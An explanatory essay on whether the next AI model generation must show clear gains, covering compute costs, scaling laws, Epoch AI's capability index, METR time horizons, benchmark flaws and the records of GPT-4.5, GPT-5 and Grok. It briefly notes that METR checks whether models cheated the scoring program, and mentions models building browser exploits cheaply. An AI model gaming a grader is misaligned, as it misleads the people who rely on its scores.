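# AI scaling and the next model generation: must it show clear gains to justify more investment?

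## What is AI scaling, and why does each model generation cost more?

AI scaling means improving AI models by making them larger and using more computing power and data. It has been the main route to better language models since about 2020, and it is expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates the inputs to AI development, and its work is the source of much of what outsiders know about the size of training runs.

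A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program tunes until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this tuning takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

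Historically, most of that went into pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) training comes later: the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it according to whether it succeeds. Reasoning models are models that have learned through RL to work through a long chain of steps before they answer. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and every answer uses further compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, including letting a model use more compute per answer. In the report's assessment, larger pretraining runs still help too.

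Algorithmic progress lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, because better methods need less compute. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. A developer can use that saving to build a cheaper model, or a better one for the same money. At the frontier, budgets have kept rising despite these savings.

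### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives the basic form, which in terms of compute is:

L = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p, so a confident correct guess adds almost no error. C is training compute. L∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets the initial amount of removable error, and the exponent α sets how fast that error shrinks as compute grows.

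For language α is small. Suppose it is 0.05, let L∞ and a both equal 1, and count compute in multiples of some starting run:

| Training compute | Loss | Error above the floor | Removed by the last tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 1.891 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 1.794 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 1.708 | 0.708 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 1.631 | 0.631 | 0.077 |

Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the removable error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. That removes about 11% of what is left, so each step removes less than the one before while using more compute. Going from 1 to 10 uses nine extra units of compute to remove 0.109, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 uses 9,000 extra units to remove 0.077. The compute needed for a given reduction in error therefore rises about elevenfold with each tenfold step. Halving the removable error takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly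 a million times as much.

The formula has no point at which returns stop. The error above the floor, plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, is a straight line with slope −α. But the line summarizes measurements, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can change from one range of sizes to another.

### Two rules for spending a compute budget

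The formula came from experiments at OpenAI. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many versions of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets had from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Changing the network's proportions fortyfold moved the loss only slightly. Scale mattered much more, and the loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

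Those fits had no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added the floor term, L∞, and found that the same form fitted images, video and mathematics problems. For images of 8 by 8 pixels the floor was 3.13 and the exponent 0.19, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the removable error. They could not yet estimate a floor for language. The 0.05 exponent therefore describes how the whole loss shrinks, including the part that can't be removed. A fit that subtracted a floor would give a larger exponent on a smaller quantity. The table above illustrates the shape of the curve and is not a forecast for any real model.

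A developer with ten times more compute can train a bigger model, train on more text, or do some of each. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of the increase into size, because they had observed that larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens. They found that with compute C, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. For a tenfold increase in compute, that means a model about 5.5 times larger trained on about 1.8 times as much text. The field largely followed this advice. By early 2022, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and the Megatron-Turing model (530 billion) had all been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

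Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then overturned the advice. They trained over 400 models. In one of their methods, they fixed the total compute, trained models of different sizes with it, and plotted the final loss against size. The best size for that budget was the one with the lowest loss, since smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones had seen too little text. Repeating this for nine budgets, they found that the best size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51, where C is the total compute. Doubling the model's size should therefore come with about twice as much text.

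They also fitted a formula with a separate penalty for each shortage:

L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

Here E is the floor, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, p and q are fitted constants. Because compute C is about 6ND, raising N means lowering D when the budget is fixed. With the best split, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−pq/(p+q)), which gives the one-variable law with α equal to pq/(p+q). That law therefore assumes that the developer has divided the budget well. A developer who puts it all into size, or all into data, does worse than the law predicts.

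Their test model, Chinchilla, had the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion), and it was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run because it was smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustment made at each training step, which normally falls as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through. A run measured mid-schedule has a higher loss than one planned to finish at that point, so this distorted the estimated value of different amounts of data. Most of the earlier models were also very small. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later reconstructed part of Hoffmann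 and colleagues' data and found that the confidence intervals on their two-penalty fit were implausibly narrow.

Both rules are now outdated. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but developers who expect heavy use often train a small model well past it, because they pay for the extra training once and save on inference with every answer. Neither rule covers RL training. The shape of the curve has held up, and so has the need for more training text, since Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a one-trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens.

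### What counts as a generation

A model generation is a new flagship model with its own large training run, not an update of an existing one. Epoch AI counts models in much this way in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

OpenAI's numbering became an informal measure of a model generation. GPT-3 used roughly a hundred times more training compute than GPT-2, and GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times more than GPT-3. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another step of that size would need about 2 × 10²⁷. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 25 times as much as GPT-4. Developers disclose little, so larger runs may well exist. Still, the difference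 in compute between successive flagship models is now much smaller than it was between those GPT versions.

Version names are a poor guide to scaling. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it claimed a cost per task about 40% below that of Opus 5. A new version number can mean a new pretraining run, more RL training on top of an old one, or a cheaper way of serving a model with much the same ability. Judging scaling by whether "version 6" beats "version 5" requires knowing which of these happened, and developers usually don't say.

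### What a frontier run costs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (5 November 2026 edition) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4 to 6 times). That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold. At that rate, compute grows a hundredfold in a little under three years.

Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in training compute. The compute a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. The remaining factor, about 3.5 a year, has to come from higher spending, and it matches Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in training costs. Developers buy or rent more chips and use them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. People often confuse the growth in cost with the growth in compute. Raffel,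 for example, says that cost rises fivefold a year, when fivefold is the annual growth in compute.

The price of a single run is harder to state because it depends on which costs are counted. The writer Dror Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, counting only energy and a share of the hardware's price. As of July 2026, that run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. This is about a doubling each year, well short of 3.5 times. I would not take the gap as evidence of a slowdown, because the database has cost estimates for only some models and the newest flagships are the most likely to be missing.

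The final training run is also a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs behind released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. Anthropic's spending was similarly weighted toward development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Another $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Raffel cites leaked OpenAI documents that suggest training costs of roughly $10 billion, which fits a whole research programme far better than a single run.

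### Error, ability and profit

People who argue for building the next, larger model tend to conflate three claims: that error keeps falling, that abilities keep improving, and that the spending pays off.

The evidence is strongest that error falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues saw this trend hold across eight orders of magnitude in compute, and Henighan and colleagues saw it in several kinds of data. Extrapolating the trend is less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they noticed some curvature at high compute budgets in what should have been a straight line.

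It is less certain that abilities improve as loss falls, and customers pay for abilities. Henighan and colleagues took image-generating models whose loss had almost reached its floor and retrained them to recognise objects. Accuracy kept improving with model size, which suggests that the last small reductions in loss can reflect useful knowledge. Their mathematics results were less encouraging: on problems harder than those in training, a larger model did better only to the extent that it already did better on familiar ones. Even Chinchilla, which beat Gopher by 7.6 points on average across the 57 MMLU subjects, scored lower in four of them. Because RL training and longer inference now supply much of the improvement, neither rising nor flat test scores show whether the pretraining curve still holds.

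Profit depends on what buyers will pay for the extra ability, and Raffel is sceptical that they will pay enough. He compares AI models to airliners. Boeing saw the 747 as a sideline to its supersonic project, yet sixty years later airliners still look like the 747, because halving the flight time was not worth the cost. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small interface bug. The model built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. A weaker model with decent tools could probably do that kind of work. But Raffel's examples are mostly tasks that models already handle, and his argument is weaker for tasks that no current model can finish, where a larger model has no cheaper competitor.

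## What counts as a clear advance between model generations?

People judge a new model by six main tests: a higher score on a combined index, a longer time horizon, success at tasks no earlier model could do, the same ability at lower cost, users' preference, and new revenue. These tests can give conflicting results for a single release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that it matched the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on one combined index and trailed it by three points on another. About two weeks later, he wrote in *AI #197* that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, an older model.

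### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number for a model's general ability, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems. Percentages from different benchmarks are not comparable, because 60% on a hard benchmark can reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore works out how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models tested on several of them. If most of those models do worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A, then B is harder, and Epoch AI can compare a model tested only on A with a model tested only on B.

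For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that links ability to expected score. In simplified form:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − d)))

S is the expected score, x is the model's ECI, d is the benchmark's difficulty (the ECI at which a model gets half the marks), and k sets how steeply scores rise with ability. The fitting program estimates every x, d and k together to match the observed scores as closely as possible. The units are arbitrary, chosen by Epoch AI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the scale has no maximum.

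Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That month Epoch AI also adopted a Bayesian method for the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced it to give better-justified uncertainty ranges and direct comparisons between models. Under the new method, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The lead over Opus 5.5 is not a clear advance, because there is still more than one chance in four that Opus 5.5 is the better model. The 99% figure makes the ranking nearly certain but doesn't show how large the gain is, because with enough test results even a tiny lead can become near-certain.

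A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks. A programmer and a mathematician could therefore each correctly name a different model as the advance.

Developers can also tune models to score higher on well-known benchmarks, and they choose which results to publish. Epoch AI limits the effect of selective publication by running its own tests and collecting independent results. It still warns that it may overestimate some models, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks.

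In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection. Calling a model "a big leap" requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature, and he argues that no such scale exists for AI. He compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the equal spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, and Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about need not rise in step with the ECI. Lewis's objection does not affect rankings of models. It counts most against comparing a gain made in 2023 with one made in 2026, and claims that progress is accelerating or stalling usually depend on such comparisons.

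### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in human working time, an approach it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives the model the same tasks, with six attempts at each, and checks the results for cases where the model cheated the scoring program. Finally, it fits a curve for the probability of success, P, against human time, t:

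P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/β), or a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, and not to how long a model can work alone. A model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model has even odds on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be faster.

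On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Locating the 50% point requires both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, but a strong model completes most of the set. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that it more often has to estimate the human time for the long ones instead of measuring it. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

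Changing the tasks also changes the result. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell 35% and 57%. The measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore became 2.4 to 3.6 times as large, although neither model had changed. METR noted that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which shows how wide those intervals were.

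On 20 November 2026, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

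### From test scores to real work

At the ECI's launch, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Some forecasters use this rule to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't measured. By that rule, Fable 5.2, which scores 24 points above GPT-5, would have a horizon about 28 times as long.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such estimates greatly overstate what models do at work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. The estimates derived from the ECI were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap exists because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, while a researcher's request often depends on unwritten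 knowledge. Naam acknowledges that METR's human times can be up to ten times what a specialist would need, but the gaps he finds are larger than that.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. But the October rate was still below half on tasks that a forecaster using the ECI would expect to be easy, and it ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual Epoch AI work tasks. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index. A record score is therefore good evidence that a model has improved, but much weaker evidence that it can take over a job.

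### Choosing the baseline

Whether a release looks like a large advance often depends on which model it is compared with. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, against 125.8 for GPT-4 and 147.1 for o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. The table shows both comparisons and two more for Fable 5.2.

| Comparison | Gain in ECI points | Days between releases | Points per year | Effect on the yearly rate of a one-point error |
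|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 over GPT-4 | 24.2 | 877 | 10 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 over o3 | 2.9 | 113 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-5 | 24 | 459 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 67 | 27 | 5.4 |

GPT-5 is 24 points ahead of GPT-4 but only 3 ahead of o3, so it can look like a leap or a disappointment depending on the comparison. The yearly rates of improvement are almost the same, at about 10 and 9 points, and the gaps differ mainly because more time passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A company that releases models often will tend to show smaller gains with each release, even if it is improving just as fast as one that releases rarely.

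Converting gains to yearly rates removes that distortion but makes short comparisons very sensitive to error. An error of one point in either score barely affects the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it changes the rate from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 by more than five points a year. Errors of that size are realistic. Epoch AI recalculates all scores whenever new results arrive, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's article to 169 in November's *Epoch Brief*, a change as large as the gap between GPT-5 and o3. The change of method accounts for only about one point on average.

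Analysts must also decide whether to count models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes how this choice affects estimates of Anthropic's progress. Someone who looks only at its public models can argue that the pace has been steady apart from one jump, with Mythos. Including its unreleased models makes the pace look faster, at roughly twice the earlier rate according to METR's investigation. Public models may give investors a better idea of what customers can buy, while unreleased models show more about what the research spending has achieved. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Comparing a company's models only with its own earlier ones would count this catching up as an advance at the frontier.

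### Saturated tests, faulty tests and harnesses

A benchmark saturates when leading models score so close to 100% that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Progress then seems to stop because the logistic curve flattens near the top. On a benchmark with k = 0.2, a model whose ECI equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model five points stronger scores 73%. For a model already 20 points above the difficulty, the same five-point gain raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

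Adding harder questions helps, but it involves a trade-off, which *A benchmark is a sensor* explains using the example of a designer with 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the test detects small differences, but only among models near that level. Spreading them over many levels of difficulty lets the test measure a wider range of models, but the results become noisy because there are few questions at each level.

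Perfect scores are also a problem for the ECI. On a logistic curve, only an infinitely able model would score exactly 100%, so an analyst has to treat a perfect result as slightly lower. On the benchmark with k = 0.2, treating it as 99% puts the model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and treating it as 99.9% puts it 35 points above. The other benchmarks reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters.

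Faulty questions can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100% on a benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software-repair problems. OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark. That is about 82 problems, so in the worst case a flawless programmer would score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores without any gain in ability. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected its own FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

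Results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and decides what it sees at each step. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Its post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own system for managing context. The foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons with other developers' models. The higher score is still informative for customers who will use OpenAI's system, but if it were compared with an older model's score on the standard harness, part of the difference would come from the harness rather than the new model.

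METR tries several harnesses (the software around a model) on a small practice set and picks a suitable one for each model, so a rise in the time horizon can come from a better harness as well as a better model.

### New tasks, lower cost and users' preference

Success at a task that no earlier model could do seems to avoid the problems of scales and baselines, but a developer can try thousands of problems and announce only the ones that worked. A "first" may also reflect more attempts, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Human help is also hard to separate out. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If mathematicians accept the proof, it will be an extraordinary result, but deciding how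 much of it came from the latest model would require giving earlier models the same help and the same number of attempts.

Lower cost is easier to measure and matters directly to buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in October's *Epoch Brief*, reports that this decline is faster than for any other transformative technology. A developer that matches last year's best model at half the price is therefore behind the trend. Cheaper access can also change what people do with an existing ability. Bogaart and colleagues describe how Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Until recently, such work required special access to leading models, or considerable time and expertise.

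Cost comparisons depend heavily on settings. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI ran Astra at a setting called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum setting, which typically costs the most per answer. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. OpenAI's comparison with its own earlier model is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its price per token by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens. This is a real improvement in efficiency, but it is not evidence that a larger training run would pay off.

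Users can notice faults that benchmarks miss. Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in several ways. One experienced user's opinion is weak evidence, and he may have become used to the model he prefers. Developers can gather more opinions by showing people two anonymous answers, asking which is better, and converting the results to Elo ratings, as in chess. Each equal step in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same amount, so the chance of winning might rise from 50% to 73% to 88% over two steps. Lewis's objection applies here too, because a rating measures how often people prefer one model to another, not how much better its answers are. Revenue reflects the choices of all customers, but it also depends on prices, sales effort and available computing capacity.

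### Naming the test before release

Most of these problems arise because people choose the comparison after seeing the results. An outside tester could prevent that by publishing its choice of baseline model, interval, harness and cost per task before a release.

The baseline should be the best model that any developer had released to the public a year earlier. This prevents a company that has fallen behind from presenting its recovery as an advance. Over one year, an error of one ECI point changes the yearly rate by only one point. The tester should run both models on the same neutral harness, rerunning the older model if the harness has changed. Results from the developer's own harness should be reported separately. Both models should have the same budget per task. A second, larger budget would show whether the new model can complete work that the old one can't complete at any reasonable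 price.

The tester also has to say in advance how large a gain would count. One reasonable threshold is a 95% probability that the new model is stronger and a gain of at least ten ECI points, about the yearly pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Progress has been faster since then, so a tester who takes "clear" to mean "better than the recent trend" should set a higher threshold. The standard should also include real work tasks graded by people, like those Hong used, because the index alone isn't enough. The tester should keep those tasks secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

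Like any test score, a pass would not show how much the extra training compute contributed. Perplexity measures pretraining more directly. It equals e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. In the illustrative scaling table above, raising compute from 1,000 to 10,000 units lowers perplexity from about 5.5 to 5.1. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time in November 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they all measured their models on the same text and counted tokens in the same way.

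## Which model generations since GPT-4 were clear advances?

GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Mythos (April 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) were all clear advances over the best models of a year earlier. GPT-4.5 (February 2025) disappointed most people even though it used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. The successes don't by themselves prove that scaling works, because GPT-5 used a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, and the developers of Mythos and Astra have published too little to show how much of the gain came from scale.

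### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had finished an initial round of training in September but had fallen short of the company's hopes. People familiar with the work said that Orion was a smaller improvement over OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. They said it did poorly on coding questions that were not in its training data, partly because OpenAI lacked enough code to train it on.

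Google and Anthropic had similar trouble. Bloomberg's sources said that a coming version of Gemini was below Google's internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus in tests, but by less than expected for its size and cost. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that deep learning gets "predictably better with scale". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long predicted a plateau, took the reports as a victory, according to Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that scaling laws were "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe. He was betting that they would continue but was not certain.

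OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 three months later, and the company's launch figures show real gains over GPT-4o, its main model at the time. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and scored 36.7% on a school mathematics competition, against 9.3%. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 87.3% on the same competition. GPT-4.5 also cost $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o.

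In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You gave one explanation for GPT-4.5's poor reception. He believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster. The extra compute had improved GPT-4.5, but not on the task that mattered most commercially, and a cheaper method had overtaken it in mathematics.

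### Epoch AI's forecast for 2025

Shortly before GPT-4.5 came out, an Epoch AI essay predicted that the coming generation would bring a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 had used about ten times the compute of earlier models, and almost no developer had made a similar increase since. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, probably used only about twice as much as GPT-4. The essay projected that the new models would use around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about fifteen times as much as GPT-4.

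The forecast expressed compute as months of algorithmic progress. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every five months, which is at the fast end of Epoch AI's estimates, a tenfold increase in compute equals about 3.3 halvings, or 17 months of progress. The field would make another ten months of progress by the end of 2025. The total of 27 months was more than all the progress the field had made since GPT-4.

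The essay's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 90% on SWE-bench Verified and about 75% on FrontierMath. The best results that developers had reported by then were about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, from Claude Opus 4.5, and about 40% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, from GPT-5.2. Faulty tests explain some of the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified, but the shortfall on FrontierMath is too large for them to explain.

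A third prediction helps explain the other two. The essay predicted that the new models would be about ten times larger than GPT-4o, and therefore two to three times more expensive to use at first. GPT-5 launched at half of GPT-4o's price per input token. The main developers did not sell the much larger models that the forecast assumed, so although the forecast was wrong about 2025, it was not a fair test of whether a larger run would have produced the jump.

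Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came closer to such a test. It was the first released model known to have used well over 10²⁶ FLOP, 10 to 15 times the compute of Grok 2. It was far better than Grok 2 but only somewhat better than the best models from other companies, which had used about a tenth as much compute. Epoch AI's essay concluded that xAI was behind in its methods, and that the effect of scale is visible only when comparing models from the same company. This rule is sensible, but it does not fully isolate scale here because, as the essay acknowledged, xAI was also catching up on methods between Grok 2 and Grok 3. Some of the improvement would therefore have come without the extra compute.

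### GPT-5

If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT versions, its training would have needed at least 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. One reason was a shortage of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used at least 200,000, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments.

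The other reason was that RL training offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining "isn't dead" and would pick up again once the easy gains in reasoning ran out. Transformer reports that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger pretraining runs.

Many users were unhappy with GPT-5's launch. OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT the same day, then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after complaints. GPT-5 still scored 20 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of the previous summer. That is twice the ten-point threshold for a clear advance, although o3 had already achieved most of the gain.

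GPT-5 is weak evidence about pretraining, because OpenAI didn't try a larger run and had a good reason not to, since it was short of chips. Sceptics of scaling still took the smaller run as an admission that larger ones were no longer worthwhile, while supporters took the higher scores as proof that progress had not stalled.

### The Meta and xAI models

In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026), Marcus declared that two of the most expensive experiments in history had failed. He described Meta's latest model as "good but not great". Musk had conceded that xAI was "not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Most of xAI's founders had left.

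Marcus gave no compute figure or test score for either company's models. Musk's admission was about how he had built the company, and a badly run company can waste compute whether or not scaling works. To show that scaling had failed, Marcus would have needed an example of a larger model that gained little over a smaller one from the same developer, and he didn't give one.

xAI's record does support a narrower claim, which is that compute can't make up for weaker methods. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had a record training run that included a large RL stage, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" its way to a result.

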